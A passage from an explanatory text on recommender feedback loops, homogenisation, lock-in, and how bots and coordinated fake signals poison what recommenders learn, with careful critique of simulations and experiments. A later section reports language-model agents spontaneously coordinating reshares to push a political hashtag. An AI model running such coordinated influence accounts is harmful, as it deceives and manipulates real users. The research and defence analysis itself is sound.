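Their simulated community has 100 users, and ten new items arrive in each round. Every user picks one item per round and never picks the same one twice. Tastes stay fixed throughout. Users have a fairly good idea of how much they would like each item, but they also favour items near the top of the list. They choose the item with the highest value of

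liking × *n*^(−0.8)

where *n* is the item's place in the list. For tenth place the second factor is 0.16, so the top item beats a tenth-placed one that the user would like six times as much. That makes the simulated users very obedient. The formula approximates measured click rates, however, and Chaney and colleagues report that their results held with other formulas.

They tested four kinds of recommender. One ranked items by popularity, one matched item tags to users' tastes (content filtering), one used friends' choices, and one used matrix factorisation, a form of collaborative filtering that represents users and items as short lists of numbers. For comparison, they added a random ranking and an ideal one based on users' true tastes. The ideal ranking is a useful baseline because people with similar tastes would choose many of the same items even with perfect recommendations.

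When the researchers trained each recommender once, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal ranking, but the difference then faded. When they retrained it every round on all the data so far, every recommender except the random one made users more alike than their tastes warranted. This excess similarity kept growing over the rounds, without a matching gain in how much users liked what they got. Repeated retraining therefore matters more here than the use of predictions alone.

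With every recommender, the users who benefited less tended to be those whose choices most resembled their nearest neighbour's. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with minority tastes may suffer most, because a simplified model of the community describes them badly. When the researchers compared random pairs of users instead of near neighbours, popularity ranking made their choices most alike and content filtering least.

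Making users more alike was also distinct from concentrating their consumption on hits. Matrix factorisation and content filtering made users alike to a similar degree, but consumption was more unequal across items under matrix factorisation, as measured by the Gini coefficient.

Chaney and colleagues conclude that retraining encourages users to consume "a more narrow range of items". Their evidence supports this better for the community than for the individual. The simulation assumes that every user consumes exactly one new item per round, so the number of different items per person cannot fall, and the overlap measure compares users with each other. The results therefore demonstrate homogenisation across users, but do not show whether any one person's choices covered fewer genres.

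The loop can also mislead researchers. MovieLens, a site that recommends films by collaborative filtering, has released datasets that many researchers use to test new recommenders. Chaney and colleagues expect collaborative filters to do well on these data partly because an earlier collaborative filter helped produce them. In a preliminary trial, they found that reweighting the records to offset this influence could make users both better off and less alike.

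### When exposure changes tastes

Tom still liked gardening after it disappeared from his feed. Polonski's argument also requires that exposure change the person. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) studied this possibility in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, considering a single user without any influence from other people.

In their simulation, the user's interest in an item is a number μ, and the chance of a click is 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). For an item that reinforces interest, a click raises μ by a small step and a missed click lowers it by the same step. At μ = 0, clicks and misses are equally likely, so interest stays the same on average. At μ = 1, the chance of a click is 73 per cent, and each showing raises interest by an average of 0.46 of a step, which makes later clicks more likely. Below zero, misses are more likely than clicks, so interest tends to keep falling and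 indifference becomes dislike.

Jiang and colleagues call interests degenerate if they drift arbitrarily far from where they began. They prove that this happens under fairly mild conditions when the system keeps showing an item forever. But the conditions do not cover everyone. In a simpler version of the model, interest follows the rule

μ(next) = (1 + *k*)μ + *b*

With *k* = 0.5 and *b* = 0, an interest of 1 grows to 1.5, then 2.25, then about 3.4, and continues without limit. With *k* = −0.5 and *b* = 1, an interest of 10 falls to 6, 4 and 3 and approaches 2, however often the item appears. The second case resembles someone who gets bored with racing bicycles after the tenth video. Interests stay bounded whenever *k* is between −2 and 0. Platforms record clicks rather than interests, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, so it is hard to tell which case describes a real user.

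In one simulation, a user with reinforcing interests saw five items at a time from a pool of 100. With four of the five recommenders tested, both the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to five. The fifth, which picked items at random, changed the user's interests most slowly. The two with perfect information changed them faster than the two that learned by trial and error, so better predictions can make narrowing worse.

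Exploration had mixed effects here. Adding a little random noise to a recommender with perfect knowledge of the user's interests made those interests drift faster, because the noise sometimes brought up items even more habit-forming than the ones already on the list. Larger amounts of noise slowed the drift. For Tom, whose tastes are fixed, exploration can only bring back something he already likes, but a user whose tastes escalate might be better off if the system never found the most compelling material.

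Jiang and colleagues recommend combining continuous exploration with a pool of items that grows at least in proportion to time, so that no item has to keep appearing indefinitely. This remedy looks stronger than it is because they treat the items as independent of one another. A thousand new videos about racing bicycles would count as a thousand new items, yet the feed would stay on one subject. An item in their model can also be a whole category, but a platform can hardly invent new categories that quickly.

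### Loops that run through other people

Opinion models add the influence of other people. *Modelling Opinion Dynamics in the Age of Algorithmic Personalisation* (Perra and Rocha, 2018) simulates networks of 100,000 users who each hold opinion A or B. An active user posts their opinion, looks at up to 20 posts from friends, and then adopts A or B with a probability equal to that opinion's share of those posts. The paper compares four ways of choosing the posts: at random, oldest first, newest first, or those matching the user's opinion first.

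When the population started out evenly split, it stayed evenly split under all four rules. When A started at 20 per cent, it stayed there under the random and time-based rules, but fell to between 6 and 9 per cent when users were shown agreeable posts first. It fell because supporters of the minority opinion run out of agreeable posts to see. Suppose 25 posts are waiting, 5 for A and 20 for B, and each user sees 20 of them. A supporter of B sees only posts for B and has no chance of switching, while a supporter of A sees 5 posts for A and then 15 for B, and has a 75 per cent chance of switching. The minority opinion never died out, however, even when it started at 1 per cent.

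In networks where a person's friends tend to know each other, users sorted themselves into like-minded clusters even while the population as a whole stayed split 50–50. These echo chambers also helped a small minority persist. The minority shrank most in the network that had no such clusters and where everyone had a similar number of friends.

Perra and Rocha also replaced a random tenth of the posts in everyone's feed with posts for A. Support for A started at 20 per cent, passed half within 100 to 150 steps and reached nearly the whole population by step 500. In this model, a small, constant push from outside moves opinion much further than personalised sorting does. However, the simulated users are easy to sway because they have no loyalty to their opinions, trust all their friends equally and never unfollow anyone.

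The recommender's role depends on what a model assumes about people. *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion polarization*, a simulation by Sirbu and colleagues, assumes that people influence each other only if their views are already fairly close. *Assessing the impact of AI-driven recommenders on Human-AI ecosystems* (2025), a tutorial, illustrates the model with someone at 0.7 on an opinion scale from 0 to 1, who might meet people at 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.9. Without a recommender, each meeting has a 25 per cent chance. A recommender that strongly favours similar people raises the chance of meeting the person at 0.6 to 62 per cent and lowers the chance for the person at 0.1 to about 5 per cent. In the simulation, this bias increases polarisation. Perra and Rocha assume instead that users can convert after reading a few posts from the other side, so the outcome depends on whether the recommender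 shows them any such posts.

### Lock-in without predictability

Pólya's urn, a model from probability theory, is a much simpler loop than any of these. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this forever. If the colours are two songs and each draw is a play, every play of a song makes that song more likely to be played next.

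As the urn fills up, each new ball changes the share of red less. After 1,000 draws, one more ball changes it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Mathematicians have proved that the share always settles down, but the value it settles on is random. Pemantle (2007) explains in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* that, with this starting point, every final share from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. The pattern already appears after two draws, when two reds, one of each, and two blacks each have a one-third chance. If the first ball drawn is red, red has a 75 per cent chance of ending up in the majority.

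Economists call this lock-in. Late in the process, the past almost completely determines the future, but at the beginning nobody can predict the outcome, even with complete knowledge of the urn and its rules. The word "determinism" blurs this difference between an outcome that becomes fixed and one that was predictable from the start. The final mix can also be fairly balanced, since each colour ends up with at least a quarter of the balls in half of all runs.

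A small change to the rule removes the lock-in. In Friedman's urn, each draw adds some balls of the drawn colour and a smaller number of the other colour. The share of red then always returns to one half eventually, even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and only one of the other. The extra ball acts rather like exploration, since it adds to the losing colour even when that colour is not drawn.

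Approaching an even split can take a very long time, though. If each draw adds *a* balls of the drawn colour and *b* of the other, the expected distance from one half shrinks roughly in proportion to *n*^(−2*b*/(*a*+*b*)), where *n* is the number of draws. When *a* = 9 and *b* = 1, halving the distance takes about 32 times as many draws. When *a* = 1,000 and *b* = 1, it takes about 2⁵⁰⁰ times as many, a 151-digit number. A recommender that explores very little might therefore escape lock-in in theory but remain locked in for as long as the company exists.

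### The music-market experiment

The urn model leaves out listeners and differences in quality between songs. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested whether real people produce the same pattern, using a website with 48 songs by unknown bands. The 14,341 participants, most of them from a website for teenagers, could listen to songs, rate them and download them for free.

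The researchers randomly assigned some participants to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest went into one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in each world. This let the researchers observe eight separate outcomes for the same songs with similar people, which is impossible in a real music market.

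The first experiment showed the songs in a random arrangement with their download counts beside them. The second listed them in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which made the page a simple recommender that ranked songs by popularity and updated after every download.

| | Random arrangement with counts | Ranked by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of listening to the top song | about 20% | almost 50% |
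| Chance of listening to a middling song | about 7% | about 5% |
| Gini coefficient of downloads in the eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

The figures come from *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009). In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in each of the eight worlds than in the independent group. Ranking by popularity increased the inequality so much that every world in the second experiment was more unequal than any in the first.

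Success also became harder to predict. Salganik and colleagues measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's market share between two worlds. If a song had 2 per cent of downloads in one world and 6 per cent in another, the difference for that pair would be 4 percentage points. Market shares differed more between worlds that showed download counts than between random halves of the independent group. Unpredictability was about 50 per cent higher when songs were ranked by popularity, but Salganik and Watts report that this increase fell just short of statistical significance (*p* ≈ 0.06).

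Quality still affected how well songs did. The songs that did best in the independent group rarely did badly elsewhere, and the worst rarely did well. For most songs in between, almost any result was possible. Luck mattered less than it does in Pólya's urn, where the two colours are identical, but even a record company that knew exactly how much people liked each song could not have predicted which would win in a given world.

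Salganik and Watts repeated the ranked version with 2,930 people who were mostly older and came from more countries. Inequality was about the same, but unpredictability seemed lower. In the worlds with download counts, these participants listened to about seven songs each, twice as many as the teenagers had. The researchers suspect this reduced unpredictability by making good songs less likely to go unnoticed.

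In *Leading the Herd Astray*, an experiment with 12,207 participants, researchers inverted the popularity figures so that the least popular songs appeared to be the hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, though the market as a whole did not simply follow the false ranking. A recommender can turn a false early lead into a lasting one, and somebody who can fake the early numbers can exploit that.

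None of these experiments used personalised recommendations, and they mainly measured outcomes for songs rather than for people. They are good evidence that a popularity ranking concentrates attention and makes success partly a matter of chance, but we can't tell from them whether any participant listened to a narrower range of music as a result.

### Evidence from shops and streaming

Some people believed that online shops' personalised recommenders helped customers discover obscure products, while others believed that they made bestsellers sell even better. Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, used a mathematical model and simulations to argue that both could be right. A recommender that relies on past sales cannot recommend a product with hardly any sales history, however much customers would like it. It can still introduce each customer to unfamiliar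 products, but it often introduces many customers to the same ones. Each person's purchases then become more varied while total sales concentrate on fewer products.

A recommender that promotes whichever product has sold more can concentrate sales even when customers like two products equally. Suppose 30 per cent of customers accept the recommendation, and the other 70 per cent choose for themselves and split evenly. The leader gets 30 + 35 = 65 per cent of new sales. The other product would have got that share if it had happened to take the early lead. The recommender locks in a winner, but the loser keeps 35 per cent of new sales because most customers choose for themselves.

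Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, tested the idea with a randomised experiment at a large North American retailer, covering 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products. Across many product categories, collaborative filters ("customers who bought this item also bought") made total sales less diverse than having no recommendations. Filters based on purchases had a larger effect than filters based on product views, probably because people look at far more products than they buy, which gives obscure products a better chance of appearing in viewing data. Individual customers' purchases did not always become less varied when total sales did, and could even become more varied, as was possible in the 2009 model.

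Holtz's *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* describes an experiment on Spotify in which personalised recommendations instead made podcast listening more diverse across all users, although each user's own listening became less diverse. Spotify recommended podcasts matched to each person's music listening to one group, and the most popular podcasts among people of the same demographic group to the other. Users with personalised recommendations also streamed more podcasts on average.

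| | Comparison | Variety for one person | Variety across everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleder and Hosanagar, model | No recommender | Can rise | Can fall |
| Lee and Hosanagar, retailer | No recommendations | Does not always fall, can rise | Fell |
| Holtz, Spotify podcasts | Popular podcasts in the user's demographic group | Fell | Rose |

The studies disagree at least partly because they used different comparisons. The retailer's customers without recommendations could search and browse, and their choices were spread over the catalogue. Spotify's comparison group got lists of hits that were the same for many people, so almost any personalisation would have made users less alike. In the simulations by Chaney and colleagues, popularity ranking also made random pairs of users more similar than the personalised methods did, though those methods still made them more similar than ideal recommendations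 would have. Replacing a chart with a personalised list can therefore make people's choices less alike, even if those choices remain more alike than their tastes alone would make them.

The kind of product may also matter. Someone who buys a tent may get recommendations for a stove and a sleeping bag, which widen the range of things they buy. But a podcast service that matches people's musical tastes can easily give a hip-hop fan one hip-hop podcast after another. This is only a guess, since neither experiment varied the kind of product and the baseline separately.

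The Spotify experiment also provides some evidence that recommendations change later behaviour, which is one part of the loop. The personalised podcast recommendations affected what people streamed from sections of the app outside the experiment. If Spotify treated those streams as signs of users' independent tastes and trained on them, it would partly be learning from its own earlier suggestions, which is the problem that Chaney and colleagues simulated.

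Researchers have trouble following the loop any further with field experiments. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) point out in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* that people in a comparison group never fully escape the recommender, because other users' choices influence them. If recommendations turn a blanket into a bestseller, shoppers without recommendations may find it on the bestseller page or at a friend's house. The two groups then look more alike than they would if the recommender affected only the group that received recommendations, so the experiment understates its effect.

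To trace the whole feedback loop, researchers would need to know what the system recommended, which suggestions people accepted, what else they chose, and when and how the company retrained the system. According to the 2025 tutorial, such data are rarely, if ever, available. Simulations can cover hundreds of rounds of retraining, but the people in them are invented. Experiments with real customers mostly compare two groups over a limited period.

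In Barlacchi and colleagues' simulation, customers' variety was often higher when they relied more heavily on a recommender, but it still declined over time. If real customers behave the same way, the limited period matters, because an experiment that compares two groups at one moment could find the higher variety and miss the decline.

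## How automated accounts change what a recommender learns

A recommender trains on the clicks, likes and shares of bots unless the platform recognises the bots and removes their activity from its logs. People who run bots may therefore be able to change what others see without first persuading anyone.

### Three routes from a bot to a person

Suppose a bot campaigns against a new cycle lane. It can influence Tom directly, when he reads one of its posts in his feed. It can also influence him through other users. Ana reads the bot's post, changes her mind and writes her own post, which Tom then reads. Or the bot can change what the recommender learns, which can affect Tom even if he never reads a post by the bot or by anyone it persuaded. If the bot keeps liking angry posts that real people have written about cycle lanes, the recommender may learn that accounts interested in cycling respond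 to anger, and show Tom more angry posts.

Automated accounts can influence people indirectly through other users or through the recommender. Influence through the recommender can spread faster because a retrained model can change thousands of feeds at once, while opinions pass from person to person one contact at a time. Pescetelli, Barkoczi and Cebrian (2022), in *Bots influence opinion dynamics without direct human-bot interaction*, call influence through the recommender "machine-mediated indirect influence" and argue that it could be more pervasive than direct contact.

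A bot's opinion can spread far from user to user without any recommender. In the model in *The strength of weak bots* (Keijzer and Mäs, 2021), bots with little direct reach can spread their views further than well-connected ones. People whom a bot influences only slightly still resemble their friends and keep influencing them, while people whom it influences heavily may become too different for their friends to listen. *Opinion Dynamics with Memory Loss and Communication Delays* (2026) proves, for another model of this kind, that a single bot shifts the whole network once its strength passes a sharp threshold, and that this threshold does not depend on who is connected to whom. A shift in the opinions of people who had no contact with the bot is therefore not enough to show that a recommender was involved.

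Researchers know less about indirect influence than about direct contact, which they can count in replies and reshares. According to *Direct and Indirect Influence on Likes in Social Media* (2026), empirical studies of indirect influence on large platforms are still scarce. Influence through the recommender also tends to be missed because it spans two fields. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri, Pescetelli and colleagues, 2024), a review of mixed groups of people and machines, leaves out both recommenders and coordinated bot networks. It does describe another indirect effect, in which people may behave differently merely because they suspect that some accounts around them are bots.

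### How false signals enter a ranking

Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting the data a model trains on. A shilling attack is a form of data poisoning that uses fake profiles and ratings to promote an item in a recommender's results.

Automated accounts can most simply influence a recommender by inflating a count. If a platform ranks posts by likes, false likes directly raise a post's rank, and real people who then see it may like it too. The music-market experiment with inverted download figures showed how a song falsely listed as popular can become popular.

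False signals can also distort the similarities between users on which collaborative filtering relies. Take the weighted average from the example of Maya's photograph, in which Tom's record has a similarity of 0.8 to Ana's and 0.2 to Ben's. Suppose that both scrolled past some other post, so the prediction for Tom is 0. Now add a bot whose record matches Tom's perfectly and that liked the post. The prediction becomes

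(0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0 + 1 × 1) / (0.8 + 0.2 + 1) = 0.5

One false record has moved the prediction halfway to certainty because the recommender bases it on only a few users. If the bot is among Tom's closest matches, a large database doesn't protect him.

Yan and Van Roy (2009) found in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* that nearest-neighbour methods can be highly susceptible to manipulation. They contrast these with what they call linear methods, whose predictions are a weighted average of what the system would predict from honest data alone and from manipulated data alone. Suppose the honest data give Tom a 10 per cent chance of liking a post, the manipulated data give 100 per cent, and the manipulated data have a weight of 3 per cent. The combined prediction is 0.97 × 10 + 0.03 × 100 = 12.7 per cent. At that weight, manipulated data can never move a prediction by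 more than 3 percentage points.

Many recommenders store positions in an abstract space, rather than counts or lists of neighbours, and training adjusts these positions to fit the log. In *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?*, Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti (2026) trained one on links shared by nearly 40,000 French Twitter users, using 23.5 million tweets that pointed to 426,014 web domains. The data included no information about anyone's politics, but the trained model contained a left-right dimension, which the researchers recognised by comparing it with political positions they had estimated from whom the users followed. They did not study bots, but false shares could distort positions learned this way. If many automated accounts shared links to both a cycling magazine and a party newspaper, training would tend to move the two closer together, and cyclists would see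 more of the newspaper.

Coordinated activity can strongly affect recommendations even when it makes up a tiny part of the training data. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, took a recommender that the streaming service Deezer had deployed, trained it on Spotify playlists, and simulated groups of fans who each added the same song to one of their playlists. Groups controlling less than 0.01 per cent of the training data could get the song up to 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that appeared equally often in that data. Recommendations of other songs stayed largely the same, so most listeners would not notice the change.

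The fans in this scenario are real people promoting a little-known artist. Coordinated ratings can also help people who get poor recommendations. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), simulated readers with mainstream tastes gave higher ratings to niche books on the site Goodreads, and the retrained system gave readers with niche tastes much better recommendations. Coordinated ratings can therefore reduce popularity bias or add to it, and a platform that blocked all coordinated activity would also block attempts to correct its mistakes.

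### A simulation with one bot

Pescetelli and colleagues tested the recommender route by adding a single bot to a simulation with 100 agents. Each agent has a private opinion between 0.01 and 0.99. Values near either end mean confidence in one of two opposing views, and 0.5 means complete uncertainty. The starting opinions have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Agents also express a public opinion, which is the private one plus random noise. The bot's opinion is always 0.8.

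All agents are connected to each other, so only the recommender limits whom they hear from. At each of 100 steps, the recommender shows every agent one opinion, and the agent either engages with it and updates its own opinion or ignores it. For the first ten steps, the recommender picks opinions at random to collect its first training data, and the agents' own opinions stay the same. From then on, a logistic regression estimates the probability that an agent will engage, using only the distance between the agent's public opinion and the opinion on offer.

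The researchers did 100 runs with the bot and 100 without it. They paired each run with the bot with one without it and gave both the same random seed, the number that determines a computer's sequence of random draws, so that the two would start out identical.

The probability that an agent with private opinion *T* engages with an expressed opinion *E* is

*P* = α|*E* − *T*| + 2(1 − α)|*E* − 0.5|

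With α set to 0.2, this becomes 0.2|*E* − *T*| + 1.6|*E* − 0.5|. The second term increases engagement with extreme opinions. Pescetelli and colleagues describe the first term as a preference for similar opinions, but in the printed formula it increases engagement as opinions grow further apart. An agent who agrees exactly with the bot engages with it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for an agent at 0.5 and 60 per cent for an opponent at 0.2. Either the formula has a misprint or the simulation did not include the preference the text describes. The difference is fairly small, since the extremity term has eight times the weight.

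An agent that engages first discounts the other opinion according to a trust factor θ, which is 0.2:

*O* = 0.5 + θ(*E* − 0.5)

It then combines the result with its own opinion by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

*T*(next) = *TO* / (*TO* + (1 − *T*)(1 − *O*))

The bot's 0.8 therefore counts as 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.56. An agent at 0.50 moves to 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.22) = 0.56. The rule also makes agents more confident when they agree. Two agents at 0.60 who engage with each other both end up at about 0.62. Over many steps, a population that starts undecided tends to reach a confident consensus at one end of the scale or the other.

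With the bot present, the average opinion shifted by more than ten percentage points, although the bot directly influenced only about two agents per step. After 300 steps, nearly every agent's opinion differed by 11 to 15 points from the same agent's opinion in the run without the bot, mostly in the bot's direction. The effect was larger when the bot's opinion was further from the population's average.

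With the bot present, the recommender also learned a weaker relationship between distance and engagement. The slope of its regression, which describes how quickly predicted engagement falls as distance grows, averaged −4.86 without the bot and −4.08 with it, so each additional 0.1 of distance multiplied the predicted odds of engagement by about 0.62 without the bot and 0.66 with it. Pescetelli and colleagues conclude that the bot influenced the whole population partly by changing the recommender's model.

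### Whether the recommender caused the shift

The simulation shows that one stubborn account can move a population of this kind. It is much weaker evidence that the bot did so through the recommender, because adding the bot opens all three routes at once.

Despite the paper's title, agents in the simulation meet the bot quite often. Two direct encounters per step over 90 steps make 180, or nearly two for each agent. Two encounters move an undecided agent from 0.50 to 0.56 and then to about 0.62, a shift of 12 points. The effect that the paper sets out to explain is no larger, so direct contact alone could account for it, although the encounters were probably not spread so evenly and agents also influenced each other in the meantime. The paper's figure of 2 per cent of the population engaging with the bot is the share at one step, and the share over a whole run could be far larger.

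The change in slope also cannot explain the shift in opinions, because this recommender ranks opinions by distance alone. The closest opinion comes first whether the slope is −4.86 or −4.08. The predicted probabilities change, but each agent still gets the same recommendation from the same set of opinions. The shift in opinions may instead have caused the difference in slopes, since agents with different opinions produce different engagement records.

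Only a change in the slope's sign would reverse the order, and this may have happened early in the runs. Under the printed formula, an undecided agent never engages with another undecided opinion but engages with the bot 54 per cent of the time. A recommender trained on such agents would learn to favour distant opinions, including the bot's. Near a consensus, the pattern reverses, and an agent at 0.05 engages with its own view 72 per cent of the time but with a moderate 0.45 only 16 per cent. If the bot affected when the slope turned negative, it could have changed what agents saw. The published slopes cannot show whether it did, because they come from the last step of each run, when the average slope was negative in both conditions.

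To separate the routes, researchers could train the recommender on records that include the bot but never show anyone the bot's opinion. Any remaining shift would have to come through the model. They could also do the reverse, showing the bot's opinion but excluding every record that involves the bot from the training data. Further runs with random feeds would show how far the bot's opinion spreads without any learning.

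Pescetelli and colleagues tried removing the bot after 40 steps. At step 100, all agents' opinions were still shifted, but much less than in the main results. The smaller shifts are evidence against strong lock-in, at least in this simulation. They also suggest that the bot's effect depended heavily on continued contact, since the recommender could still learn from the records of the first 40 steps after the bot was gone.

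### Chance differences between paired runs

Two runs that share a random seed start identically but can diverge once an agent in one run sees the bot instead of somebody else. That agent may express a different opinion, other agents may respond differently, and the same random draws then produce different events. The paper acknowledges this problem. It is serious here because an undecided population can reach consensus at either end, so a small early disturbance could send two otherwise identical runs in opposite directions, much as the first few draws can decide the outcome of Pólya's urn.

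Suppose the bot tipped 12 of the 100 repetitions from a consensus near 0 to one near 1 and had no lasting effect on the other 88. Averaged over all repetitions, each agent would have shifted by almost 0.12. That average would make a reversal in a few runs look like a mild influence on everyone.

Chance can't easily explain why most differences were in the bot's direction, because random disturbances would favour neither end. But it could explain part of the size of the individual shifts. A simple check would be to run the simulation twice without the bot, change one agent's starting opinion by 0.01 in the second run, and measure how much each agent's opinion differs between the two runs.

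For direct influence, the paper reports that agents who engaged with the bot changed their opinions by an average of 26 per cent, measured from before to after engaging. This is hard to reconcile with the stated settings, under which one encounter with an opinion of 0.8 can move an agent by at most about six points, and one with an opinion of 1.0 by only about ten. An agent starting from 0.50 would need roughly five encounters in a row to move 26 points. It would therefore be wrong to read the figure as 26 points per encounter. It may be a relative or cumulative change, or it may come from a version without the trust discount.

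### The earlier conference version

The same researchers had presented a different version of the model at a conference in 2021, published as *Indirect causal influence of a single bot on opinion dynamics* (Pescetelli, Barkoczi and Cebrian, 2022). In that version, the probability of engaging was the distance between the two opinions, to represent people's attraction to sensational content. It had no trust discount, so a single encounter with the bot moved an agent's opinion from 0.50 to 0.80.

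| | Conference version | Journal version |
|---|---|---|
| What the printed rule rewards | Distance from own opinion | Mostly extremity, plus some distance |
| Average starting opinion | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Undecided agent after one encounter with the bot | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Agents directly influenced per step | 2.5 | 2 |
| Reported change in those agents | 30% | 26% |
| Shift in the population's average | 5% | More than 10 points |
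| Shifts in individual agents | 33 to 48 points | 11 to 15 points |

Weakening each encounter made the individual shifts smaller but the average shift larger. Chance differences in the individual figures could explain this. In the conference version, agents differed from their counterparts by 33 to 48 points, but the average for the whole population moved by only 5 per cent. Most of the individual differences must have cancelled out, with some opinions moving toward the bot's and others away. Random divergence between paired runs would produce this pattern, unlike a steady pull toward 0.8. The conference paper's discussion gives a wider range for the individual shifts, 2 to 48 points.

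The versions also differ on engagement, which was much higher with the bot in the conference version but lower in the journal version's longer runs. In those runs, the bot sometimes held agents near 0.5 when they would otherwise have reached a confident consensus near 0, and undecided agents engage less. The same bot can thus make a population more extreme or keep it moderate, depending on which way the population was already moving.

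### Simulations with realistic recommenders

Pescetelli and colleagues expected more complex recommenders to be vulnerable too, as long as they predict one user's behaviour from that of others. Li, Shao and Lyu (2026) tested several such recommenders in *CoSimRec*, using records from a news service, the film site MovieLens and the music site LastFM. Their main simulations ran for 30 rounds with 200 users and 1,000 items, and each user received ten recommendations per round. A coordinated group of accounts promoted 40 of the items.

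Li and colleagues measured the share of ordinary users' recommendations that went to the promoted items. They then subtracted the share in a matching run where the same items were available but nobody promoted them. The differences, in percentage points, were:

| Data | Random ranking | Ranking by popularity | Ranking by several signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.0 | 2.6 | 8.4 |
| Films | 0.0 | 14.1 | 15.6 |
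| Music | 0.0 | 47.0 | 39.4 |

The multi-signal ranking combined popularity with freshness, quality, the user's interests and the behaviour of other users. Random ranking, which does not use engagement, served as a control, and the coordinated accounts gained nothing from it. The one-bot simulation lacks this control, so CoSimRec is much better evidence that false signals can reach people through a recommender.

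The results cover only exposure to the promoted items. They do not cover whether Tom sees different posts by real people because a bot has changed what the recommender predicts cyclists will like. They also do not measure persuasion or show that feeds became less varied. The promoted items made up 4 per cent of the catalogue and nearly half of the music recommendations under popularity ranking, but they may have displaced an equally small set of genuine hits.

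The campaign was also very large for such a small population, making 1,120 interactions with the promoted items, or more than five for every simulated user. When the population increased to 1,000 and the campaign stayed the same size, its effect on the music recommendations declined. A campaign on a platform with hundreds of millions of users would need enormous resources to match the original ratio, although it might need far fewer to influence a small community or an obscure topic.

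Some recommenders were harder to manipulate. Li and colleagues tested LightGCN, a form of collaborative filtering that treats users and items as a network, by adding fake profiles that each promoted one of nine films. At rates of up to 15 per cent, the profiles had essentially no effect on what ordinary users saw. At 25 per cent, the promoted film's share of recommendations rose by about 3.5 percentage points, a larger effect than it sounds because a film can fill only one place in each list. Fake profiles that interacted only with the promoted film had almost no effect at any rate tested.

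Older tests of manipulation often measured how far an item rose in the rankings, which can be misleading because most users would not notice a rise far down the list. In a smaller trial with LightGCN, fake profiles at a rate of 5 per cent lifted a film by an average of 1,253 places, but it did not reach the top 20 for anyone.

Li and colleagues also tested several defences. Reranking lists for variety often failed to reduce the promoted items' share and sometimes increased it, because reranking can remove competing items and leave the promoted ones. Lowering the scores of items that received suspiciously synchronised activity worked in every setting. But the simulation assumed that the platform could detect such activity without error, even though real fans, protesters and people responding to an emergency also act at the same time.

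### Bots that run on language models

The bots in these simulations follow fixed rules. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) instead gave a language model control of every account. Ten accounts had instructions to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Half of these users were sympathetic to the campaign and half were opposed.

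The researchers compared three conditions, running each three times for 50 rounds. In the first, the campaign accounts knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were, and in the third, they also met every five rounds to agree on a strategy. Nobody instructed them to coordinate. When they knew their teammates, 96 per cent of their reshares were of each other's posts, up from 82 per cent when they knew only their goal. The strategy meetings did not raise this share further. One account explained that it was resharing a post because several teammates had already engaged with it and another reshare could bring it a wider audience.

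Reshares by ordinary users also rose, from 0.75 per campaign post when the accounts knew only their goal to 1.02 when they knew their teammates and 1.19 when they held meetings. The number of comments hardly changed, and the campaign's audience did not become more diverse. Sympathetic users adopted the hashtag quickly, most after seeing ten or fewer campaign posts, while opponents took longer. Users who adopted the hashtag did not necessarily agree with the campaign.

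In the simulation, the campaign accounts generated concentrated popularity signals on their own, so a human operator would no longer have to plan them. A recommender chose what each account saw, and some ordinary users saw the hashtag in their feeds before they had interacted with any campaign account. But the researchers measured only coordination, engagement and the spread of the hashtag, which doesn't show whether the campaign's signals changed what the recommender learned.

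Other simulations combine language-model agents with recommenders. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) describes several, including Unicoon, in which information spreads through both users' connections and a recommender. Researchers could use a simulation of this kind to separate the effects of the two by switching off one at a time. However, the agents may be easier or harder to influence than the people they represent.

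Experiments that release malicious bots on real platforms would deceive people who never agreed to take part, as Allegrini, Di Paolo and colleagues (2026) argue in *BotVerse*. A platform could study how bots affect its recommender without releasing any. It could train one copy of the recommender on its full activity log and another on the same log without the accounts it has identified as automated, then compare the feeds the two copies produce for the same users. Bots the platform had failed to identify would remain in both logs, so the comparison would probably understate their effect.

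## How much automated accounts reach people on real platforms

Nobody outside a platform can be certain which accounts are automated, so any estimate of how many bots there are, or how many people they reach, depends on how researchers label accounts.

### How researchers label an account as a bot

Most bot detectors are programs trained on example accounts already labeled as bot or human. Usually the researchers or paid crowdworkers assign the labels by looking at each profile. Some teams take shortcuts, such as buying fake followers from online vendors, treating every account that posts blacklisted links as a bot, or counting celebrities as human. The program then learns which features, such as follower counts, account age or wording, separate the two groups.

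In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) examined the datasets behind many Twitter bot detectors. They cite evidence that people are too quick to label accounts as bots when they disagree with the accounts' opinions. Some accounts are also neither clearly bot nor clearly human, such as a university's account or that of a person who automates some of their posts.

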